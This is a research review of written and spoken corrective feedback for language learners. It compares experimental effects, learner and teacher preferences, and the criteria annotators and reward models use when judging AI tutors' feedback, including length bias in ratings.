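The evidence for explaining a rule is stronger when the explanation accompanies a correction. Sheen (2007) corrected how 91 adults learning English used the articles "a" and "the" in two short stories. Of these learners, 31 received the right forms, 32 received the right forms with notes on the rule, and 28 received no correction. The tests were a fast dictation, a new story and a set of sentences with errors to correct. Both corrected groups did better than the uncorrected group soon afterwards, but on the delayed tests the group given explanations did better than the group given corrections alone.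 In *Using meta-analysis of technique and timing to optimize corrective feedback*, Schenck (2020) cautions that this result may not hold for other grammar, since Sheen tested only articles.

Shintani and Ellis tested whether an explanation could replace corrections. Their learners were low-intermediate adults in the United States, most of whom spoke Arabic or Chinese. Fifteen received direct corrections of their article errors, 13 received a handout explaining the rules for articles, and 15 received neither. All the learners then rewrote their story from memory, wrote a new one immediately afterward, and wrote a second new one two weeks later.

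Only the handout group improved significantly. They used "a" and "an" more accurately in the rewritten story and in the first new one, but two weeks later their accuracy in stories had fallen back to its starting level. That same day, they were still better than at the start at correcting "a" and "an" in isolated sentences, so they apparently remembered the rule but no longer applied it while telling a story. In a group of six similar learners who were interviewed, the three who received corrections never worked out the rule, which may explain why the corrections did so little.

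A year later, Shintani and colleagues compared the same two kinds of feedback at a Japanese university, this time on two structures at once. One was "a/an" again, and the other was the conditional in sentences such as "If he had married her, he would have lived in Italy". Students listened to a passage twice, took notes and had 20 minutes to reconstruct it in writing. A week later they received feedback, and some of them rewrote their text with the feedback in front of them. Everyone then wrote a new text the same day and another two weeks later. The scores for the conditional, from 140 students, were as follows:

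| Group | Before feedback | Same day | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections and rewriting | 20% | 84% | 61% |
| Corrections only | 19% | 82% | 54% |
| Rule handout and rewriting | 21% | 81% | 55% |
| Rule handout only | 28% | 78% | 55% |
| No feedback | 27% | 20% | 32% |

The scores only weakly support Shintani and colleagues' conclusion that the effect of corrections lasted longer than the effect of the handout. After two weeks, the two groups with corrections averaged about 57% and the two with handouts about 55%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers drew their conclusion because the groups with corrections were significantly ahead of the students without feedback, while those with handouts were not. The groups with corrections had started about six points lower, so they gained a little more, but the experiment doesn't establish that the effect of one kind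 of feedback lasts longer.

None of the groups improved on "a/an". Shintani and colleagues think the students concentrated on the conditional, which mattered more to the story and received more corrections. If so, correcting one error can draw attention away from another.

Brown, Liu and Norouzian (2023), in *Effectiveness of written corrective feedback in developing L2 accuracy*, brought the evidence together in a Bayesian meta-analysis. This method combines the data with a starting assumption about likely effects, and gives a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true average. They collected 52 studies with uncorrected control groups and set aside five results so large that they would have distorted the averages, which left 50 studies. For each comparison, they took the corrected group's gain in standard deviations and subtracted the control group's gain. These standard deviations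 describe how much the gains varied, so the results are not on quite the same scale as Lyster and Saito's. The project's descriptive results for each type of correction are:

| Type of written correction | Extra gain over uncorrected learners | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct correction | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.66) | 29 |
| Marking where the error is | 0.53 (0.14 to 0.92) | 16 |
| Error codes | 0.48 (0.28 to 0.69) | 17 |
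| Metalinguistic feedback | 0.50 (0.10 to 0.91) | 9 |
| Direct correction with metalinguistic feedback | 0.72 (0.40 to 1.05) | 13 |

The first four averages are almost the same, and the average for the combination Sheen tested is somewhat higher. All the ranges overlap, and the studies behind each average differ in their learners, grammar and tests. But every range lies above zero, which counts against Truscott's view that no form of correction helps. Truscott's 2007 meta-analysis found a slightly negative effect, though Bruton objected that most of its evidence came from the 1996 article.

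Raters who prefer either direct correction or underlined errors are therefore not clearly choosing the less effective method. The evidence gives more reason for concern if they consistently rate a correction lower because it includes a short explanation.

### Correcting one error type or all of them

Focused correction deals with only one or two types of error, while comprehensive correction, which many researchers call unfocused, deals with all of them. Brown and colleagues found an average effect of 0.70 for focused correction, 0.34 for comprehensive correction, and 0.35 for correction of a handful of error types. If the focused and comprehensive studies are treated as independent, the difference between their average effects is somewhere between almost zero and about 0.7.

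Part of that gap comes from how researchers measure the outcome. Suppose a learner makes 20 errors in a text, four of them in the past tense, and correction halves the past tense errors. A study that counts only past tense errors will show a 50% improvement, while one that counts every error will show 10% for the same learning. Focused studies also tend to test forms with clear rules, most often English articles, so their results may not apply to errors in general.

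Experiments that directly compare focused and comprehensive correction avoid some of these problems. Sheen, Wright and Moldawa (2009) found clear gains from focused correction and little gain from comprehensive correction, and Farrokhi and Sattarpour (2012) also found focused correction more effective. Ellis, Sheen, Murakami and Takashima (2008) found no difference, but they reported that the comprehensive group also received many corrections of the target error. More recently, Deng and colleagues compared focused and comprehensive error codes. According to Reynolds and Kao, students who received focused codes used articles more accurately in new writing, while the benefit for singular and plural nouns was in the revised essays.

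Reviewers also disagree about what a 2015 meta-analysis by Kang and Han found. Reynolds and Kao cite it as evidence that focused correction works better, while ELT Research Bites' *Written Feedback*, a summary for teachers, reports that it showed no such advantage.

Comprehensive correction seems to work, even if focused correction works better. Reynolds and Kao pooled 40 studies of comprehensive correction and found an average effect of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.68) on tests within about a week. A practical argument for it is that teachers usually want students to write more accurately in general. Shintani and Ellis reply that a teacher who focuses on a different form in each assignment can cover a lot of grammar over a year.

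This makes it difficult to judge a rater who sees a single exchange. A reply that corrects only "go" in a paragraph with six errors may look careless, but it could be the right choice in a lesson on the past tense, and the rater would need to know what the lesson was about. However, the experiments don't support replies that also rewrite correct wording.

### Proficiency, revision and delay

Direct correction should suit weaker learners better, because they are less able to work out the right form themselves. ELT Research Bites tentatively draws the same conclusion from Kang and Han. The descriptive results from Brown and colleagues showed no reliable difference between proficiency levels, but they could hardly have shown one. Only three studies involved beginners, and when two people independently classified the learners' proficiency in six studies, they often disagreed.

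The evidence is also mixed on whether learners need to revise their texts after being corrected. Chandler (2003) found that students who revised each text straight after correction became more accurate from the first assignment to the fifth, while students who put off revising for weeks did not. Shintani and colleagues take this and similar studies as evidence that revision strengthens the effect of correction. But in their own experiment, students who had rewritten their texts averaged about 57% on the conditional two weeks later, compared with about 54% for those who had not. In the studies collected by Brown and colleagues, the average effect was 0.49 when students had to revise and 0.67 when they did not, though the second figure comes from only six studies. Revision without correction seems to achieve little. Frear (2012) found that it had no effect on past tense forms, and the Dutch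 pupils who revised without feedback did worse than those who received it.

The benefit of correction fades more clearly in individual experiments than in averages across studies. The Japanese students' scores on the conditional fell by 23 to 28 percentage points within two weeks of receiving feedback. In the Bayesian meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.71 on immediate tests and 0.46 to 0.56 on later ones, which means much of the benefit lasted.

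Reynolds and Kao report the opposite pattern for comprehensive correction, with the average effect rising from 0.53 on immediate tests to 0.76 on tests at least three weeks later. Learners probably did not improve after the feedback stopped. Only ten of the 40 studies had a delayed test, and one of those ten reported an effect of 5.74, which would add nearly 0.6 to a simple average of ten results. Brown and colleagues had excluded results of that size.

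## Which corrections do learners and teachers say they want?

Learners usually ask for more correction than their teachers want to give, and most would rather be shown the right form than find it themselves. These findings come from surveys, which measure what people think is useful and seldom what they later learn. The surveys matter here because a developer could ask either group to judge an AI tutor's replies, and the two groups would often choose differently.

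### How much to correct

Learners and teachers differ most over how many errors to mark. *Written corrective feedback* (Amrhein and Nassaji, 2010) gave matching questionnaires to 33 adult learners of English and 31 teachers at two private language schools in Canada. Thirty-one learners (94%) but only 14 teachers (45%) thought a teacher should mark every error in a piece of writing. Eight teachers and no learners chose marking only the errors that get in the way of the meaning.

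Opinions about correcting speech divide in a similar way. For *Thai EFL Teachers' and Students' Beliefs About Oral Corrective Feedback*, Phisutthangkoon (2025) surveyed 62 teachers and 164 third-year students of English at four universities in southern Thailand. About 66% of the students and 37% of the teachers agreed that it is useful to correct all of a speaker's errors. In *Targets and Sources of Oral Corrective Feedback*, Ha and Nguyen (2021) found that Vietnamese high school students welcomed correction even of errors that did not affect communication, while the 24 teachers they interviewed were generally more selective.

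More than three quarters of the Canadian learners who gave a reason said they had to see all their errors to improve. Some learners also have social or practical motives for wanting correction. One Thai student said that people who speak accurately look smart. The Vietnamese pupils face a multiple-choice leaving exam that mostly tests grammar and vocabulary, and *High school EFL students' beliefs about oral corrective feedback* (Ha, Murray and Riazi, 2021) found that those learning English for exams were keener on correction than those learning it to communicate.

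Among the Canadian teachers who explained how much they would mark, more than half gave a reason based on what students like, saying that students appreciate the right forms and want to know them. A teacher who judged AI feedback in the same way would partly be predicting the learner's satisfaction, and a developer who had hired teachers for their knowledge of learning might not notice.

Some of these percentages depend on how the researchers worded the question. Ha and Nguyen cite a warning from Li (2017), in *Teacher and learner beliefs about corrective feedback*, that words such as "all" and "only" may sway people's ratings. Rating statements one at a time also lets people agree with conflicting ones. About 73% of the Thai students agreed that it helps to correct errors only when the listener can't understand, and 66% agreed that it is useful to correct everything, so more than a third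 must have agreed with both.

Liu and Wu (2019), in *Same Goal, Varying Beliefs*, surveyed 70 students, mostly Arabic-speaking men, and 16 teachers in an intensive English programme at an American university. The students had to choose which errors they wanted marked. "All errors" received 58% of their choices, "major errors" 36% and "a few types of errors" 6%. The weakest students, however, chose major errors more often than all errors. Fourteen of the 16 teachers thought it helpful to mark a few types of error, and six thought it helpful to mark all errors.

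The experiments on writing somewhat support the teachers' preference, but they don't show that students are wrong to want everything corrected. Correcting everything improves later writing on average, though perhaps less than focused correction does. It would have a drawback if corrections of minor errors drew students' attention away from more useful ones. Shintani and colleagues suspected a similar competition for attention in their Japanese experiment. For speech, most of the evidence concerns forms that a lesson was designed to practise, so it can't show whether correcting every slip would help the students who want it.

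### The right form, a hint or an explanation

Amrhein and Nassaji showed their participants an example of each kind of written correction and asked them to rate it from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful). The average ratings were as follows:

| Written response to an error | Learners | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Right form with a comment | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Right form only | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Pointer to a grammar book, dictionary or worksheet | 2.8 | 3.6 |
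| Comment without the right form | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Error marked, nothing more | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The learners' ratings depended mainly on whether the feedback gave them the right form. The teachers most liked a comment that left the learner to make the correction, but the learners rated it below the midpoint of the scale. Some teachers objected that students don't understand corrections or pay attention to them, and others that teachers shouldn't make up for students' carelessness. Many learners thought the teacher's job was to supply more than a hint. Most of the learners who commented on simple error marking said it showed them where the error was but didn't give them enough information.

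Almohawes (2025), in *Undergraduate EFL learners' preferences for three different types of written corrective feedback*, found much the same at a Saudi university. Most students preferred direct correction, partly because it was easier to understand, and they did not want indirect correction. Their questionnaires suggested that they were unsure about metalinguistic feedback, but in interviews they described it as interesting and memorable. A developer's conclusion about metalinguistic feedback would therefore have depended on which of the two methods they used.

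Liu and Wu's student questionnaire comes closest to the way developers collect preference data. The students saw seven sentences with errors and picked the correction they wanted for each. Of their 447 choices, 215 were for the right form with an explanation, 111 for the right form alone, 104 for an error code and 17 for a mark that only showed where the error was.

These students strongly preferred one correction to another that may teach equally well. If they had chosen only between the right form alone and the bare mark, in the same proportions, they would have picked the right form 111 times out of 128, or 87% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a gap of about 1.9 points. Yet in the meta-analysis of written correction by Brown and colleagues, the two kinds of correction had similar average effects, with the bare mark slightly ahead. A reward model trained on these students'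 choices would learn their strong preference for the right form. Following that preference would probably do little harm, but the size of the gap would not measure how much anyone learned.

The students' views on explanations fit the evidence better than their teachers' views do. Students most often chose the right form with an explanation, which also had the highest average effect in the studies that Brown and colleagues pooled, though the ranges overlapped. Only nine of Liu and Wu's 16 teachers called this combination helpful, while 13 approved of error codes. The comparison is rough because the teachers could approve of every option and the students had to pick. A third of the Canadian teachers who commented on corrections with explanations said that they were useful but took too much time. That objection largely disappears when a computer program writes the explanation, so teachers' views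 of what is practical when marking thirty essays may be a poor guide to what an AI tutor should do.

Preferences about spoken correction vary more from place to place. In the Thai survey, the proportions who agreed that each type is beneficial were as follows:

| Type of spoken correction | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Recast | 88% | 82% |
| Explicit correction | 73% | 63% |
| Metalinguistic feedback | 69% | 55% |
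| Elicitation | 67% | 65% |
| Repetition of the error | 62% | 55% |
| Clarification request | 59% | 40% |

The Thai teachers and students both preferred recasts to other kinds of correction, and in interviews one teacher and one student said they liked recasts because they do not draw attention to the error. But this also means that learners often don't recognise a recast as a correction. A student who approves of recasts on a questionnaire is thinking of ones that a researcher has pointed out, and may miss many recasts in conversation.

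Several surveys summarised by Ha and colleagues rank the types of correction differently. In Lee (2013), 60 advanced learners, all graduate students in the United States training to be teaching assistants, rated explicit correction highest and metalinguistic feedback lowest. The Vietnamese pupils whom Ha and colleagues surveyed ranked metalinguistic feedback first. Zhu and Wang (2019) found that Chinese undergraduates preferred prompts to explicit correction. Phisutthangkoon cites a Polish survey by Tomczyk (2013) in which 81% of students but only 47% of teachers favoured explicit correction. Lee's learners may have rated metalinguistic feedback lower than the Vietnamese pupils did because advanced learners need rules explained less often, but the groups also differed in country, age and reasons for learning, so proficiency may not be the cause.

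Learners' liking for explicit correction need not conflict with the classroom experiments, in which explicit correction and prompts had almost the same average advantage over no correction. These surveys don't show a general dislike of prompts, which would be more worrying, at least for forms the learner has already been taught, because prompts did somewhat better than recasts in those averages. Two thirds of the Thai students approved of elicitation, and the metalinguistic feedback that the Vietnamese pupils liked best often works as a prompt. Clarification requests, the prompts that give a learner the least information about what went wrong, came last in both surveys, so learners may object to vagueness more than to having to find the answer.

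Proficiency may change what learners want from written correction too. The six most advanced students in Liu and Wu's survey chose error codes for nearly half of their answers, far more often than the other students. It makes sense for students who can fix their own errors to ask for a hint, but six are too few to establish a pattern.

### When to correct, and how gently

Half of the Thai students agreed that teachers should correct errors immediately, compared with 29% of the teachers. Other surveys described by Ha and colleagues also found that students wanted quick correction. In one, by Davis (2003), 86% of 97 undergraduates wanted teachers to correct errors as soon as possible to prevent bad habits. But 73% of both the Thai students and their teachers agreed that correction should come after the student finishes speaking. Some students apparently found either timing acceptable.

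Teachers who prefer to wait are mainly concerned that interrupting students can break their flow or embarrass them. One Thai teacher used to correct errors immediately but stopped after realising that students could lose confidence. Two of the six students interviewed in the same survey agreed that interruptions could have this effect.

The evidence on learning doesn't clearly favour either side. The theoretical case for recasts depends on learners hearing the right form while they still have the meaning in mind, which supports the students. But Phisutthangkoon cites Ellis's 2009 judgement that it was hard to say how immediate and delayed correction differ in their effects. We therefore can't yet judge raters by the timing they prefer.

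Most teachers and students want correction to be friendly. In Thailand, 95% of teachers and 86% of students agreed that teachers should correct in a friendly and kind manner. In Liu and Wu's study, all 16 teachers approved of feedback that combines praise and criticism, and 48 of the 70 students chose it. Another 18 students wanted to hear only about their weaknesses, and just four wanted to hear only about their strengths. Averages for different types of correction don't show whether a kind tone improves learning.

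Teachers' fear of making students anxious also explains part of the gap between teachers and learners over how much to correct. Ha and Nguyen describe a survey by Agudo (2014) in which 63% of 55 trainee English teachers in Spain thought teachers should correct only some errors, to avoid discouraging students. According to Ha and colleagues, Li's 2017 synthesis found that students were willing to receive immediate, explicit correction, while teachers worried about its emotional effects.

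Anxious students don't always prefer gentler correction. In a survey summarised by Ha and colleagues, Zhang and Rahimi (2014) compared 80 Iranian students with high anxiety and 80 with low anxiety. Both groups rated explicit correction and metalinguistic feedback as the most effective types and preferred immediate correction. In *Learners' preferences for oral corrective feedback*, however, Zhao (2015) surveyed 147 university students learning Chinese and found that attitudes to explicit correction, recasts and prompts varied with anxiety.

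Neither result shows how correction affects anxiety, because the researchers asked students for their opinions rather than comparing students who had received different amounts of correction. Surveys of current students also miss anyone who quit because of correction. Teachers may remember those students, which is a reason to take the teachers' worry seriously even when their current students say they want more correction.

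### Does believing in a correction make it work?

Learners' preferences could affect how well a correction works. Amrhein and Nassaji cite the argument that students who think a type of correction is useful pay more attention to it and so learn more from it. *Teachers' and Students' Beliefs and Perspectives about Corrective Feedback* (2021), a handbook chapter reviewing the research, concludes that learners' beliefs are an important factor in how they engage with correction, particularly written correction. If this effect is strong, ignoring what learners want could make a good type of correction less effective.

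Ha and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that learners' beliefs and preferences can affect the outcome of correction, though each study looked at a different outcome. Kartchava and Ammar (2014) found that students' beliefs about the importance of correction influenced whether they noticed that a teacher was correcting them. Akiyama (2017) found that a preference for particular types of correction could affect how often learners responded to a correction immediately. Sheen (2007), who measured learners' attitudes in an experiment on "a" and "the", found that beliefs could affect how well correction worked.

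Only the finding attributed to Sheen is about how effective correction is. Many corrections can help only if the learner notices them, but a learner can notice a correction and still make the same error days later. An immediate response to a correction is even weaker evidence of learning. In an experiment by Mujtaba and colleagues, described by Reynolds and Kao, students' belief in written correction was unrelated to how well it worked, which is evidence against a strong effect of belief.

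Giving learners the type of correction they prefer makes sense only if the best type differs between learners and their preferences predict which type that is. Even a reliable link between valuing correction and learning from it would not show this. Suppose learners who value correction gain 12 points from recasts and 17 from prompts, while learners who doubt its value gain 6 and 11. Belief predicts learning, because the first group gains six points more from either type. But prompts are five points better for both groups, so a tutor who gave recasts to everyone who preferred them would be choosing the less effective correction for those learners.

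To test this, researchers would ask learners which of two types of correction they prefer, then assign the types at random so that only some learners get their choice. Weeks later, everyone would take the same test without help. If people who prefer recasts learn more from recasts, and people who prefer prompts learn more from prompts, their preferences help predict which type will teach them more. If one type works better for both groups, the preferences may predict only who will be pleased. The two experiments that collected both preferences and test scores, by Nagata in the 1990s and by Kim and Mathes in 2001, can't show which is true, because their published results compare types of feedback and not learners who got their preferred type with learners who didn't.

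Correlations leave the same doubt. *How Learners' Corrective Feedback Beliefs Modulate Their Oral Accuracy* (2022) reports on a questionnaire and a speaking test taken by 76 learners of Chinese. The title implies that beliefs affect accuracy, but comparing the beliefs of more and less accurate speakers can't establish this, because people may also change their minds about correction as they improve. Zhao's students said their preferred types of correction helped them notice errors and motivated them to learn, but these impressions are better evidence of satisfaction than of learning.

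Learners sometimes distinguish between the feedback they like and the feedback they think teaches them more. The Vietnamese pupils in Ha and Nguyen's survey preferred their teachers to correct them, although they believed that correcting their own errors was effective and wanted training in how to do it. In Canada, 11 of the 17 learners who commented on being sent to a grammar book or dictionary said that correcting themselves helps students remember their errors, but the learners as a group rated this kind of feedback only 2.8 out of 5 on average. A developer would get different answers from such learners by asking which reply they liked and which would teach them more.

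Satisfaction still has some value because learners who dislike a tutor may stop using it, but what satisfies them can change. Amrhein and Nassaji describe an experiment by Plonsky and Mills (2006) in which a teacher explained his approach to written correction to his students. Their opinions of correction then changed significantly. A learner who rejects hints might accept them after hearing why the tutor gives them, so a preference recorded before any explanation may be a poor guide even to later satisfaction.

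## What do annotators reward when they judge AI feedback to learners?

Learners in the surveys mostly wanted teachers to show them the right form. Annotators who judge AI tutors' replies are often told to reward replies that withhold the right form. Others follow criteria that give credit for supplying it, and some pick whichever reply they think is better. What a reward model learns about correction therefore depends a good deal on which kind of project supplied its data.

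### Ranking replies to set criteria

In FEAT, the English tutoring dataset by Seo and colleagues, annotators ranked five replies to each wrong answer about a text. A person wrote one reply, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote one each, and two versions of the much weaker GPT-2 wrote the others. The top-ranked replies had to give specific, accurate information and guide the student without stating the answer. Accuracy took priority over guidance, so an accurate reply that gave the answer away ranked above a hint that got a fact wrong.

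In one published example, about the yearly cost of college, annotators ranked GPT-4's reply first. It told the student that $10,000 covered only tuition and suggested adding books, housing and personal expenses. The human writer's reply, which only stated the full cost, ranked fourth. The last-ranked reply opened with "good effort!" and ended with a question, but it also made the nonsensical claim that people who attend college earn years of free education.

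The same criteria would give a fairly definite ranking of feedback on "Yesterday I go to the cinema". The metalinguistic clue "You need the past tense" would come first because it is accurate and leaves the learner to find "went". The recast and the explicit correction would come in the middle because they are accurate but supply the form. "Pardon?" would probably come last because it contains no information about the error, even though it leaves the learner to find the form. A reward model trained on such rankings would learn to score the metalinguistic clue well above the explicit correction. The classroom studies don't support that gap, since explicit correction and mixed prompts had almost the same average advantage over no correction.

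Withholding the answer also makes more sense for reading than for grammar. A student who has misunderstood a passage can reread it to find the answer, but a learner who has never met the word "went" can't work it out by rereading "Yesterday I go". A wrong answer about a text may also contain no language errors. The FEAT rankings are therefore weak evidence of how annotators would judge feedback on a language error, even if they used the same two criteria.

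For the automatic part of FEAT, Seo and colleagues took questions about stories for children in the first four school grades and used a randomly chosen wrong option as the student's answer. Three language models each replied with and without instructions to meet five criteria: the two that the annotators used, plus guidance, diagnosis of the student's misunderstanding, and encouragement. The replies written to the criteria automatically counted as better. In the published examples, the losing replies tell the student that fixing the window was very hard, while the winning ones refer the student back to the part of the story about difficult jobs.

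Models trained on the human rankings scored 0.77 to 0.80 for agreement with the annotators, and models trained only on the automatic pairs scored about 0.69 to 0.76. The measure compares the top reply in the model's ranking and the annotators' ranking, then the top two, and so on up to all five, and averages the proportion they share. (This calculation reproduces the score of 0.88 that Seo and colleagues give for the college example.) Shuffling the replies at random would score 0.6 on average, so the models trained on human rankings got at most about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

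Human rankings are expensive, so developers have a reason to rely on automatic labels. One of the models did better when trained on the automatic pairs plus only 5 to 10% of the human-ranked data than when trained on all the human rankings alone. But both kinds of label are based on much the same criteria, so agreement between them shows that a language model can follow the researchers' idea of good feedback, but not whether annotators share that idea.

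Learners might well have ranked the replies in the opposite order. In Amrhein and Nassaji's Canadian survey, learners preferred being given the correct form to getting a comment that left it out, while teachers preferred the comment. The FEAT criteria match the teachers' preference. If a developer dropped the criteria and let learners choose freely, the resulting reward model could score replies higher for giving the answer.

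### Criteria for written corrections

In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025) studied errors in 456 sentences by learners. Two of the researchers, both with experience of teaching English, recorded which of 81 gaps in knowledge each error suggested and whether it broke a general rule. They then wrote a two-part comment on each error, explaining what was wrong and suggesting how to fix it.

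Coyne and colleagues labelled each suggestion as a direct correction, which gives the exact change ("Change 'eat' to 'ate'"), or a hint, which describes it ("Change 'eat' to the past tense"). Their framework is meant to support hints for errors that follow a rule and direct corrections for the rest. A learner who writes "put down the fire", for example, can't work out from any rule that English speakers say "put out". Teachers seem to make a similar distinction. Coyne and colleagues cite a study by Ferris, Hyland and Hyland (2006) in which teachers gave direct feedback on 65% of errors that no rule covers, but only 37% of errors that a rule covers.

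Four other teachers, each with at least seven years' experience, then rated comments from the human writers and from several systems built on GPT-4o. They did not know which comments came from where. They answered yes or no to questions about whether the comment:

- was relevant to the error and factually correct
- explained what was wrong and why
- explained how to fix the error
- was easy enough for an intermediate learner
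- contained anything out of place, such as chatbot phrases

The raters also gave an overall score from 1 to 5. They had to record whether each comment was direct or a hint, but neither kind counted as better, and both can explain how to fix an error.

The overall scores hardly reflected how often the feedback included hints. The human writers gave hints 41% of the time and averaged 4.45. Four of the systems gave hints at most 3% of the time, even though their instructions encouraged hints and included examples, and they averaged between 4.48 and 4.50. A fifth system, which filled in templates, gave hints about as often as the human writers but averaged only 4.18. Its lower score seems to come mainly from badly chosen templates, because its comments averaged 4.40 when the template fitted.

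If a developer turned these scores into preference data, a reward model would learn almost nothing about when to hint, and the tutor would probably keep correcting errors directly. Research on written correction gives little reason to object to that. Nearly all the comments explained the error, so the comparison is between explanations that include the correct form and explanations that don't. In the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, corrections with explanations had a somewhat higher average effect than metalinguistic feedback alone, but the ranges overlapped widely. That evidence roughly justifies the teachers' lack of a clear preference, though Coyne and colleagues did not test whether anyone learned from the comments.

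Researchers can also count a ready-made correction as a strength. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) studied comments on 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. They used a language model to identify each problem a comment raised and check whether the comment pointed to a specific part of the essay, made a suggestion and gave a correction the writer could apply directly. They treated these features as signs that a comment was specific and potentially helpful, reasoning that second language writers need to see their problems and how to fix them.

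"Change 'go' to 'went'" would therefore gain credit under Wang and colleagues' criteria and rank below a good hint under FEAT's, while its score would not change under Coyne and colleagues' criteria. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a graduate student finishing a literature review mainly needs a better text, whereas a child in a reading lesson needs to practise reading. It becomes a problem when a developer combines such data to train one tutor, because the combined data show which reply won but not the purpose behind each judgement.

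### Choosing between replies in mathematics

The closest evidence to free choices between tutoring replies comes from mathematics. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) used MRBench, a set of 192 conversations in which a student has made a mistake. Each conversation comes with several replies from people and language models, and earlier annotators had labelled the replies for eight qualities, such as whether they locate the mistake or reveal the answer.

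Macina and colleagues had added up these labels with equal weights, which produced many ties. Petukhova and Kochmar guessed at better weights, giving the most to locating the mistake, offering guidance and being coherent, and almost none to an encouraging tone. They then asked four people to compare pairs of replies and either choose the better one or call both good or both poor. They deliberately made the choices difficult by using mostly pairs with similar weighted scores.

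After the first round, the four annotators discussed their choices and agreed on an order of importance. The table shows this order beside the FEAT criteria.

| Quality of the reply | Place in the mathematics order | Human rankings in FEAT | Automatic pairs in FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, relevant, doesn't contradict the student | 1 | First priority | Included |
| Shows that there is a mistake, and where | 2 | Not used | Included as diagnosis |
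| Guides step by step and makes the next step clear | 3 | Not used | Included as guidance |
| Addresses the main misunderstanding | 4 | Not used | Included as diagnosis |
| Doesn't give away the final answer | 5 | Second priority | Included |
| Clear and coherent | 6 | Not used | Not included |
| Encouraging | Not listed | Not used | Included |

Annotators in both projects put accuracy first, but they differed over how much it matters to withhold the answer. In FEAT's human rankings, withholding the answer is the only other criterion that counts. The mathematics annotators ranked it fifth, and they preferred a full solution once hints had failed. This resembles Doughty and Varela's classroom experiment, in which learners received recasts only after a prompt had failed.

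The order is a summary the annotators negotiated, and it doesn't fully explain their choices. One student answered 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2. A reply that reminded the student to multiply before adding had the higher weighted score, but the annotators preferred "Great try! What was your first step?" That reply barely indicates a mistake, although the order ranks indicating a mistake above giving guidance. Their choice still seems sensible. Adding first would have given 66, so that mistake doesn't fully explain the answer of 99, and asking about the first step might reveal what went wrong.

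The four annotators agreed well overall (0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well on replies with similar weighted scores (0.62). In one pair, three annotators preferred a question that let the student discover an inconsistency, and one preferred a reply that pointed it out. Petukhova and Kochmar suggest that the right choice ideally depends on the student's confidence, persistence and liking for discovery, but the annotators had only the conversation to judge from. All four had at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing, and Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge that teachers or students might rank the qualities differently.

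The annotated pairs were too few to train a reward model, so the researchers made more. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite existing replies to improve or worsen one quality at a time, for example by making a reply vaguer about where the mistake was. Other rewrites changed every quality at once. Because each rewrite stays close to the original, the model can learn from the pair which difference matters. Two people checked samples of the pairs and agreed with the intended winner 97% and 92% of the time.

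The researchers tested their reward models on 414 pairs based on the annotators' choices, where guessing would get about half right. A small model trained only on the artificial pairs chose the annotators' favourite 69% of the time. Training on the weighted scores alone gave 68%. The figure rose to 74% when they combined the weighted scores with artificial pairs in which one reply was better at identifying and locating the mistake. It also reached 74% when they instead used pairs in which one reply was better at addressing the misunderstanding. The best general-purpose reward model they tried reached 68%.

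The improvement to 74% is promising but uncertain. Petukhova and Kochmar tried 14 combinations of weighted scores with a single group of artificial pairs, and the results ranged from 67% to 74%. With 414 test pairs, chance can easily move a score by two points, and picking the best of 14 makes a lucky result more likely. Two larger models gained at most one point from the same combinations. The safer conclusion is that a very small model can match general reward models many times its size when its training pairs focus on teaching.

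Applying the mathematics order to language correction involves some guesswork. Replies that make the error noticeable would rank high, and these address the main weakness of recasts. Prompts would also rank high because they leave work for the learner, even when the learner has never met the form and so has nothing to retrieve.

### Length, praise and agreement

Even with careful criteria, raters may respond to features that have little to do with teaching. Most of the evidence for this comes from general chatbot conversations. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two replies. They had a language model judge which reply showed more of a given trait, then compared its judgements with the users' votes.

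Each trait's score could range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation to the votes. Structured formatting scored 0.17, longer replies 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. If one reply in every pair had been clearly longer, 0.16 would mean that users chose it 58% of the time. Replies that ended with a follow-up question scored −0.03, or almost no relation. This is weak evidence that raters wouldn't mind prompts such as "Yesterday I…?", because a prompt asks the learner to supply the correction, while these follow-up questions were added to full answers. None of these scores shows why users voted as they did, since a longer reply may also be more complete.

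Annotators' preference for longer replies varies between datasets. In MultiPref, where experts and non-experts judged the same conversations, Findeis and colleagues found that both groups preferred longer replies, but experts less strongly (scores of 0.30 to 0.32, against 0.37 for non-experts). In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred replies were on average less than 2% longer than rejected ones (956 characters against 940).

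Length seems to matter more in judgements of feedback to learners. In *FOXGLOVE*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 69 argumentative essays by American twelfth-graders from 14 trained writing instructors and four language models. The models' comments averaged 87 words and the instructors' 38. Two other instructors rated 105 of the comments without knowing their source. On comments about particular sentences, the models scored higher on all of the seven qualities except tone, with leads of 1.85 points out of 5 for specificity and 1.40 for how easily a student could act on the comment.

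When Liu and colleagues estimated what the ratings would be for comments of equal length, those leads fell to 0.45 and 0.42. Length alone accounted for three quarters of the variation in specificity scores, even though raters had instructions that length should not affect specificity. The adjustment may go too far, because it attributes as much of the ratings as possible to length before comparing the sources. If the models really were more specific, it would attribute some of that advantage to length. Longer comments also have more room for useful detail.

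The clarity ratings are harder to defend. Under the guidelines, raters had to judge whether a high school student would understand each comment, and to penalise wordiness. They rated the models' comments as clearer than the instructors', even though a standard readability formula put the models' comments at college level and the instructors' at about eighth or ninth grade. Readability formulas are crude, but expert raters may be poor judges of what is easy for someone who knows less. The problem could be worse with language learners, because the explanation may be in a language they are still learning.

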